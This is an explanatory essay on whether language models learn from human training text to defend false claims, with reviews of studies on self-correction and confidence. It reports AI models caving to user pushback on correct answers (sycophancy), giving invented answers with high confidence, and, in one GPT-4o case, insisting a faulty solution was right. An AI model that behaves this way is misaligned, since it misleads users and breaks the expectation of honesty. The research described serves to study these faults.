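Olmo 3's developers replaced peS2o with 238 million PDF documents that they crawled themselves. These PDFs may still include retracted papers with no retraction notice, since a copy on a university website may stay unchanged after the journal marks its own copy as retracted.

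In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. When the models did identify a retraction, they usually gave the wrong details.

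The models did better than random guessing. They wrongly called only about 0.1% of valid papers retracted, and all three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, when chance would predict fewer than one. They had evidently learned about some famous cases. These results may understate what they had learned, because they often answered that nothing in the abstract indicated a retraction, as if the question were only about the abstract.

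Chatbots that can search the web still make mistakes about retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025, asking five questions about each. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for 8 papers. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Some of these tools look up papers as they answer, so the failures can come from poor searching as well as from training.

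Other 2025 tests had similar results. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots identified, on average, fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly identified as retracted almost 18% of the valid papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthesiologist with many retractions, compared with 4.5% of other authors' valid papers. The chatbots seem to have associated retractions with Boldt's name more than with particular papers.

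The Swiss research magazine Horizons describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT assessed the quality of retracted or otherwise discredited papers, 30 times each, and never mentioned a retraction. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025) posed 93 questions about stem cells, each based on a retracted article. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted articles in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in only one. The difference suggests that how a model finds and uses sources matters a great deal, even if all the models were trained on much the same papers.

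### Speakers repair their words in public

Even unfiltered written text would contain few of its writers' corrections, because they make most of them before anyone else reads the text. Someone who types "Paris" but means "London" deletes the word. A speaker who makes the same mistake has to add something like "sorry, London", so listeners hear both the mistake and the correction.

Linguists who study conversation call this repair. In a 1977 paper, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described a preference for self-correction, meaning that speakers tend to fix their own words even when a listener has spotted the trouble, and the listener often only prompts them. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* lists the five kinds of prompt the three researchers found in English, from "huh?" to a guess at what the speaker meant. *Repair* adds that the prompt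 very often comes in the turn right after the problem.

Repairs are common in conversation. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) cites studies in which speakers completed their own repairs in 16% to 24% of utterances, and other people completed them in 3% to 6%. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) studied conversations in 12 languages and found that listeners prompted a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

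Most of these repairs fix a slip of the tongue, a word someone didn't catch or a misunderstanding, and few withdraw a false claim. But they show that people constantly say something, notice a problem and replace what they said, while finished prose contains only the replacement.

Some written text is closer to speech. *The Common Pile v0.1* includes two decades of chat logs from channels about the Ubuntu operating system, where people couldn't edit messages after sending them. It also includes automatic transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube videos, though speech-recognition software may remove false starts. In Wettig and colleagues' sample, transcripts of speech made up only 2.5% of web text, and many of those were probably interviews that an editor had cleaned up.

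Reddit falls somewhere in between. Goddard and Gillespie examined 3,750 posts and their comments from 25 communities, and in 58% of these discussions somebody prompted a repair. But 45% of the prompts received no reply. Ignoring someone who asks "what do you mean?" would be strange face to face but is easy on Reddit, and the person who wrote the unclear comment may never have come back. Training text that includes these threads therefore contains many requests for clarification with nothing after them.

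### Text written by AI

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the mistakes of AI-detection software. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year before that. It ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

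At that rate of growth, the share in January 2025 would have been about 11%. Olmo 3's web data go back many years and end in December 2024, so AI-written text should make up a smaller share of its training set than of one collected today.

AI-written text could change how often training text contains admissions of error. Chatbots often apologise when a user corrects them, and people post some of these conversations online. If such transcripts became common, a model's training text might contain more apologies from chatbots than admissions from humans. But Visokay and colleagues counted pages with AI-written text of any kind, and apologies are probably rare among them, because someone who uses a chatbot to write a hotel description, for example, publishes the description without the conversation in which they corrected the chatbot.

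Quality filters might make apologies more common in training text than on the web as a whole. Filters that favour text resembling chatbot conversations could give a high score to a page that contains an apology. Page counts alone are not enough to measure the size of this effect.

### Searching for "I was wrong"

Researchers can now count any phrase in several open training sets. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search index that covers 5 trillion tokens from Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so all the places where "I stand corrected" begins are next to each other. The program finds the first and last of these and calculates the count from the distance between them, typically in a fraction of a second.

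*Counting Clues* (2025), which used the index for medical terms, explains that capital letters and leading spaces can change the counts. "I stand corrected" might therefore need a separate search when it starts a line. A search for "I was wrong" would also return false matches, such as "I wish I was wrong", as a search for "you're right" does in forum threads.

A better method would use the count only to find candidates. The index can also find documents in which two phrases, such as "that's not true" and "I was wrong", occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. A researcher could draw a few hundred of these at random and read them. But defences are much harder to search for than admissions, because people who defend a claim just go on arguing, without using any standard phrase.

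It is unclear whether anyone has published a count of how often people in a training set's text defend a challenged claim and how often they retract it. Without such a count, the ratio has to be estimated.

### A rough estimate of defences and admissions

For each source of text, the estimate multiplies three numbers:

defences = share of the training text × challenges per million tokens × fraction defended

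The same calculation with the fraction admitted gives the number of admissions. Partial concessions count as defences here, because the author keeps the claim.

| Source | Share of text | Challenges per million tokens | Defended | Admitted | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 6.3% | 680 | 51% | 4% | 45% |
| Question-and-answer pages | 0.6% | 500 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
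| Personal blogs | 17.4% | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 14.4% | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The shares of text are measured, and combine Olmo 3's training mix with Wettig and colleagues' breakdown of web pages before quality filtering. Everything else in the bottom three rows is an assumption. For example, the row for blogs assumes that one post in 100 answers a critic and that a tenth of those posts admit an error. Wikipedia is missing because its articles contain no challenges once the talk pages are removed.

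The first row is partly measured. On Reddit, 3.4% of comments disagree with someone, or 680 challenges per million tokens, assuming an average of 50 tokens per comment. The 45% without a reply is Goddard and Gillespie's figure for requests for clarification. For challenges that get a reply, the row uses the rate from ChangeMyView, where about 7% of answered comments earn a delta. Both figures are imperfect substitutes, because people who ask for clarification aren't claiming there is an error, and people sometimes award a delta without admitting one.

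With these inputs, a million tokens of training text contain about 24 defences, 2 admissions and 21 challenges that get no reply. That is around 11 defences for every admission. Changing one input at a time moves the ratio a good deal.

| Change | Defences per admission |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Forum users admit 1% of the challenges they answer, instead of 7% | 29 |
| Forum users admit 20% of them | 4 |
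| Question-and-answer pages have five times as many challenges | 7 |
| One blog post in 100 admits an error, instead of one in 1,000 | 6 |
| Newspaper corrections count as admissions, at one story in 100 | 8 |
| Web pages after the FineWeb-Edu filter | 8 |
| Web pages after the DCLM filter | 9 |

The filters change the amount of argument much more than the ratio of defences to admissions. Text filtered with DCLM has about 37 defences per million tokens and text filtered with FineWeb-Edu has only 14, but the ratio is nearly the same. The ratio depends mostly on how often people concede when they reply. If they concede in a fraction r of replies in every source, the ratio is (1 − r) / r, whatever the mix of sources. It is 99 to 1 when r is 1%, 3 to 1 when r is 25%, and 1 to 1 only when r is 50%.

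The estimate counts replies, as ChangeMyView's rate per comment does, so it makes authors look more stubborn than a count of final positions would. Probably 20% to 44% of political or social posts on ChangeMyView lead to a delta, so if each post counted only once, the ratio of posts without a delta to posts with one would be between about 4 to 1 and little more than 1 to 1.

Even if admissions are rare, a large training set can contain many of them. At two per million tokens, Olmo 3's training set would contain roughly 14 million, along with about 145 million defences. If each challenge and its reply together take up 100 tokens, such exchanges make up only about 0.5% of the text. Nearly all the rest consists of authors making claims that nobody on the page disputes.

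## Does a model learn from this text to defend its claims?

A model may, to some extent, learn from this text to defend its claims, but the evidence is indirect, and post-training can change the behaviour a great deal. In one careful comparison, base models usually kept a correct answer when a user objected, while post-trained versions of the same models gave it up more often, which is the opposite of what people would expect if models simply copied human stubbornness.

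### The imitation argument

The case for thinking that models learn stubbornness from people has three steps:

1. People rarely admit errors in writing.
2. A language model reproduces the patterns in its training text.
3. So a model that has made a false claim will defend it.

The first step is mostly true, although even rare admissions probably number in the millions in a large training set. The second is too vague to support the conclusion. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next in a particular text, so what matters is how often an admission follows a context like the one the model is in:

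P(admission | context) = times an admission follows the context / times the context occurs

Suppose a training set contains a million statements, readers challenge 1,000 of them, and the author replies each time. In 100 cases the reader clearly refutes the claim, for example by linking to an official timetable, and in the other 900 the reader only says that the claim sounds wrong.

| Challenge | Number | Defended | Admitted | Admission rate |
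|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refutation | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Vague objection | 900 | 882 | 18 | 2% |
| All challenges | 1,000 | 922 | 78 | 7.8% |

These invented authors admit an error in only about one in 12,800 statements and write 12 defences for every admission, close to the rough estimate for real training text. But a model that had learned the patterns perfectly would still predict an admission 60% of the time after a clear refutation. It would tend to defend a claim only when the objection was vague, which is often reasonable because a vague objection gives little reason to think the claim is false.

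The way a model generates text can exaggerate these differences. If it always gave the most likely reply, it would admit the error after every clear refutation and after none of the vague objections. If the 60% were 40%, it would never admit an error. This is a simplification, because models generate text one word at a time, but it shows how a modest human tendency could become fixed behavior in a model.

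No one knows how often people concede after a clear refutation. ChangeMyView's posters gave a delta to about 7% of the comments they answered, but that average covers weak arguments as well as strong ones. People who ignore a challenge also leave no reply for a model to learn from. A chatbot has to reply, so it can only imitate the people who answered, and they may be more or less willing to concede than those who stayed silent.

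The argument's conclusion also assumes that a model treats certain claims as its own. A base model can continue a text by anyone, including both sides of a quarrel, so anything it has learned about defending claims is about authors in general. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to avoid the phrase "I believe" when testing a base model, because a model learns in post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model.

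### Errors that writers delete

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Physics of Language Models* that models may fail to correct a mistake immediately after making it because writers remove their mistakes before publishing, which leaves few examples of such corrections in finished text.

Mathematical web pages fit this description. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for four habits of good problem solvers in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text. The four included verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working). Both were infrequent, even though working mathematicians do them routinely.

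Gandhi and colleagues studied why two small base models responded so differently to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. The task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. Before training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only habits that a model already shows at least occasionally.

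To test whether the text was responsible, the researchers further pretrained copies of Llama on two sets of 8.3 million tokens from OpenWebMath, one with many examples of the four habits and the other with very few. After the same reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen, and the one trained on the second improved little. A larger Qwen model had rewritten the documents as questions, thoughts and answers, so it might have passed on some of its style. But it rewrote both sets, so the rewriting alone can't explain the difference.

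Olmo 3's main pretraining set is about 700,000 times as large as the extra text. A small amount of the right text can therefore matter a lot if the model sees it late in training, even if such text is rare overall. The experiment supports the idea that models pick up habits of self-correction from text, and it weakens the idea that those habits are hard to acquire when examples are rare in the whole training set.

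In a separate test, the researchers first trained Llama on Countdown solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers. It later did as well as a model that had started with correct solutions. The habit of checking and backtracking evidently mattered more in the examples than the right answers did.

Ye and colleagues had tighter control over the text, because they pretrained small models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems. Each problem described quantities, some of which depended on others, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms of a school. A solution had to calculate each quantity after the ones it depended on, and the typical mistake was to start on one too early. In some versions of the training text, the researchers inserted such mistakes, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then by another attempt at the step.

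Training on mistakes made the models more accurate. On problems longer than any in the training text, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free text to 94% with text in which each step had a 50% chance of containing an inserted error. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained on errors saw fewer problems, which if anything put it at a disadvantage.

Even when the chance of an inserted error was 20%, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely one at every point in the training text, and the text went back after an error. The model could therefore learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make more of them. The imitation argument leaves out this difference between how often a pattern appears and what follows it.

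A model pretrained only on correct solutions was much better at noticing its mistakes than at fixing them. With very little extra training, it could detect errors in its steps with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers used such a detector to make the model redo any faulty step, its accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on errors and corrections raised accuracy on the same problems to 95%.

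Ordinary pretraining text seems to contain enough corrections to teach models some ability to correct errors. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. The ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens showed it on all six of the study's tasks.

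This study followed models during pretraining, so later training on chatbot conversations can't explain its result. But it tested models on reasoning that contained planted mistakes, without anyone challenging them, and repairing a calculation is different from withdrawing a disputed claim.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected even when it is able to fix it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the researcher writes the wrong answer into the model's reply and lets the model continue.

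If the model corrects the user's error but lets the same error stand in its own reply, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's, and 28% of the time when it was in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, on tests that ranged from trivial questions to long maths solutions. A smaller group of models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and tracking objects. Two older commercial models also had large blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

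When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Some models then did about as well as related models that had learned to reason at length.

| Model | Accuracy with the error in its reply | After adding "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |

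The word "Wait" shows why context matters more than the overall frequency of corrections. A correction is likely to follow it, and Tsui suspects that models learn this association in pretraining. But models don't tend to write "Wait" after their own mistakes.

### Is post-training to blame?

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to post-training data. The ordinary sets of example answers used in post-training contain almost no correction markers. In OpenAssistant, OpenHermes2.5, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 collection, the median example has none, and 95% have at most one. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170.

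The markers are a crude measure of corrections, because the list includes "but", "however", "no" and "alternatively" as well as "wait" and "hold on". As in forum debates, a writer can use "but" to introduce a defence, so a median of 170 doesn't mean 170 corrections. The zeros are more informative, because so many false matches should inflate the count, and it still shows almost no corrections.

Training a model on text that corrects errors may not make it better at correcting its own. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on another language model's solutions to about 6,000 maths problems. The share of solutions that turned a wrong answer into a right one ranged from none to all. Models that had seen more of these corrections were no better at fixing their own wrong answers than models that had seen only confirmations of answers that were already right.

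Tsui did find a benefit from training on corrections. After brief training on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average blind spot fell by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about maths, but the model improved on maths errors too, so it had probably learned a general habit. The two studies measure different things, since Tsui planted the errors and *First Try Matters* used the models' own answers. Together, though, they suggest that such training may do more to make a model reconsider than to help it find the right answer.

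The treatment's success doesn't prove that post-training caused the problem, because a treatment can work without addressing the cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through both pretraining and post-training, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Pretraining text could produce the same gap. Writers delete most of their own errors, so text probably contains many more examples of "that's wrong" about someone else's sentence than about the writer's previous one. A model trained on this text might well correct a user's error but let its own stand. Tsui's results fit both this explanation and the one about post-training data.

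Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that pretraining matters. They tried to teach error correction to a model pretrained only on correct solutions, using LoRA, which trains only a small number of additional parameters. This didn't work well, though Tsui used LoRA successfully on Llama. The difference is probably that Llama's web text already included some corrections, so it only had to be trained to use what it had learned, while Ye and colleagues' pretraining data had none. They could still teach their model the skill by retraining the whole network, but this took as much training as pretraining on corrections from the start.

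Tsui replies that people write many of the example answers used in post-training and choose between alternative answers, and that they strongly prefer polished answers without visible mistakes. Examples and ratings produced by AI reflect the same preference, because the models behind them learned from people too. On this account, models imitate the human habit of presenting a clean final version, which is different from defending an error after someone has pointed it out.

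The 64.5% figure doesn't measure the share of mistakes that models leave uncorrected in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors, including some that the models would hardly ever make. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had really made when these were presented as someone else's, and many of the rest may have been beyond their ability. The study also tested only whether models correct themselves unprompted, since no one objected to their answers.

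### Concessions in essays by people and models

*Argument Collapse* provides some evidence about the preference for polished writing. It compares essays that people wrote for New York Times debates and Boston Review forums with essays by five language models on the same questions. In some pairs, the human and the model made the same main argument. Two scoring models trained on human preferences favoured the language models' essays, which won a majority in every debate that wasn't tied. A scoring model for creative writing showed no clear preference, so the advantage may depend on what a scorer has learned to reward.

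The essays also differ in what follows a concession paragraph.

| Next paragraph | People, New York Times | Models, New York Times | People, Boston Review | Models, Boston Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the writer's case | 47.1% | 40.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| A proposal | 14.6% | 28.5% | 9.3% | 11.7% |

After conceding a point, people went back to arguing their case more often than models did. In the New York Times debates, models were about twice as likely as people to move on to a proposal, such as a reform that takes the objection into account. Neither sequence involves withdrawing anything, so both are closer to a partial concession than to an admission. The percentages measure only what people and models do after conceding, not how often they concede.

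Models also took strong positions less often. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of their essays strongly supported or opposed the proposition, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. If models had simply learned to be as firm as human opinion writers, the shares should have been closer. But these models had been through post-training, which may have taught them to be cautious. The New York Times had also invited its contributors to debate, which probably encouraged strong opinions.

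An essay contains no critic who answers back, so it can't show how a model responds to a challenge. Researchers have to question a model's answers to find that out.

### Challenging models before and after post-training

The most useful comparisons test the same model at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user even when the user is wrong. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

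The questions were divided into fifths by how strongly the model preferred its answer. The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they abandoned almost none in the fifth where their preference was strongest and no more than 20% in any other fifth, except that Qwen2.5 abandoned more in the two fifths where its preference was weakest. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their answers in the weakest fifth and between 6% and 52% in the strongest.

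The base models' behavior fits the imitation argument, since people on forums usually stand by a claim when someone objects, but it also has simpler explanations. Documents tend to be consistent, so a text that has given B as the answer will probably give B again. The objection also contained no evidence, and all the answers were correct, so keeping them was right. A model that gives up a correct answer has made a false admission, which doesn't show what it would do if it were wrong.

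Users had more influence when they named an alternative. If the user replied "I think the answer is B" after a correct answer of C, the post-trained models switched to B in 61% to 100% of cases. In three of the model families, they switched almost as often on their highest-confidence answers, but Qwen2.5's post-trained model switched on only about a quarter of these. Among the base models, Mistral's stopped switching when its confidence was high, while Llama-3.1's switched about half the time regardless of confidence.

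Yao and colleagues found that training on people's preferences does not always increase this compliance, although it is a common explanation, since people like to hear that they are right. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers complied most often, and preference training then reduced compliance. In the OLMo-2 family, compliance grew at each stage of post-training.

Post-training also makes models more confident, which can work in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues measure a model's firmness by how far its answer is ahead of the one the user suggests:

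lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's answer 20%. The lead is the log of their ratio, log 3, or about 1.1. After post-training, the probabilities might be 95% and 1%, for a lead of about 4.6. If the user's opinion reduces the lead by 2 in both models, the base model changes its answer and the post-trained model does not. In the tests, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20.

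This extra firmness applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions and found that base models made high-confidence errors on 38 to 104 of them, or 0.2% to 0.5%. They usually gave their wrong answers a low probability. After post-training, models often gave near-certain probabilities to invented answers. In one Mistral model, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.017 to 0.264. If models defend false claims only when they are confident in them, much of that behavior probably comes from post-training.

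Post-training can therefore make a model more or less willing to change its answer, depending on the situation. When a user's opinion comes with the question, a post-trained model's greater confidence often keeps it from changing its answer. When the user objects afterwards, the model tends to give in. This may be partly because post-training gives users' opinions more influence inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The ten components that did most to carry a stated opinion in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the components that retrieve the answer had hardly changed.

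Other studies of base models have conflicting results. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, and another by Gupta and colleagues which concluded that base models "barely cave". The studies used different models and different ways of holding a conversation with a model that has not learned to take turns. Yao and colleagues had to leave out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Unfortunately, Essential AI had used the same model to track self-correction during pretraining.

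A few results concern false claims. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared how readily pretrained and post-trained models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families accepted valid corrections and how well they resisted misinformation.

| Type of question | Accepting valid corrections, before → after post-training | Resisting misinformation, before → after post-training |
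|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| School maths | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.16 → 0.42 |

The pretrained models readily accepted valid corrections, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining makes models stubborn. But they also scored low on resisting misinformation, so they may have accepted whatever they read. Post-training made models much better at rejecting false statements about maths, though they also accepted slightly fewer true ones. However, using information from a user or a document is different from withdrawing a claim in an argument.

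Finished assistants can defend a mistake. Ye and colleagues describe a 2024 version of GPT-4o that could insist its faulty solution was correct even after a user wrote, "I am very sure you made a mistake in Line 1". This is one example from an old model that had been through both stages of training, so we can't tell from it where the behaviour came from.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining on how a model defends a false claim. Researchers could isolate it by pretraining two models on text that is identical except that writers admit their errors after clear refutations in one copy and defend them in the other. The researchers would then refute false claims that each model had made, both before and after post-training, to see whether any difference survived. Ye and colleagues' experiments show that this kind of control is possible with small models and artificial text.
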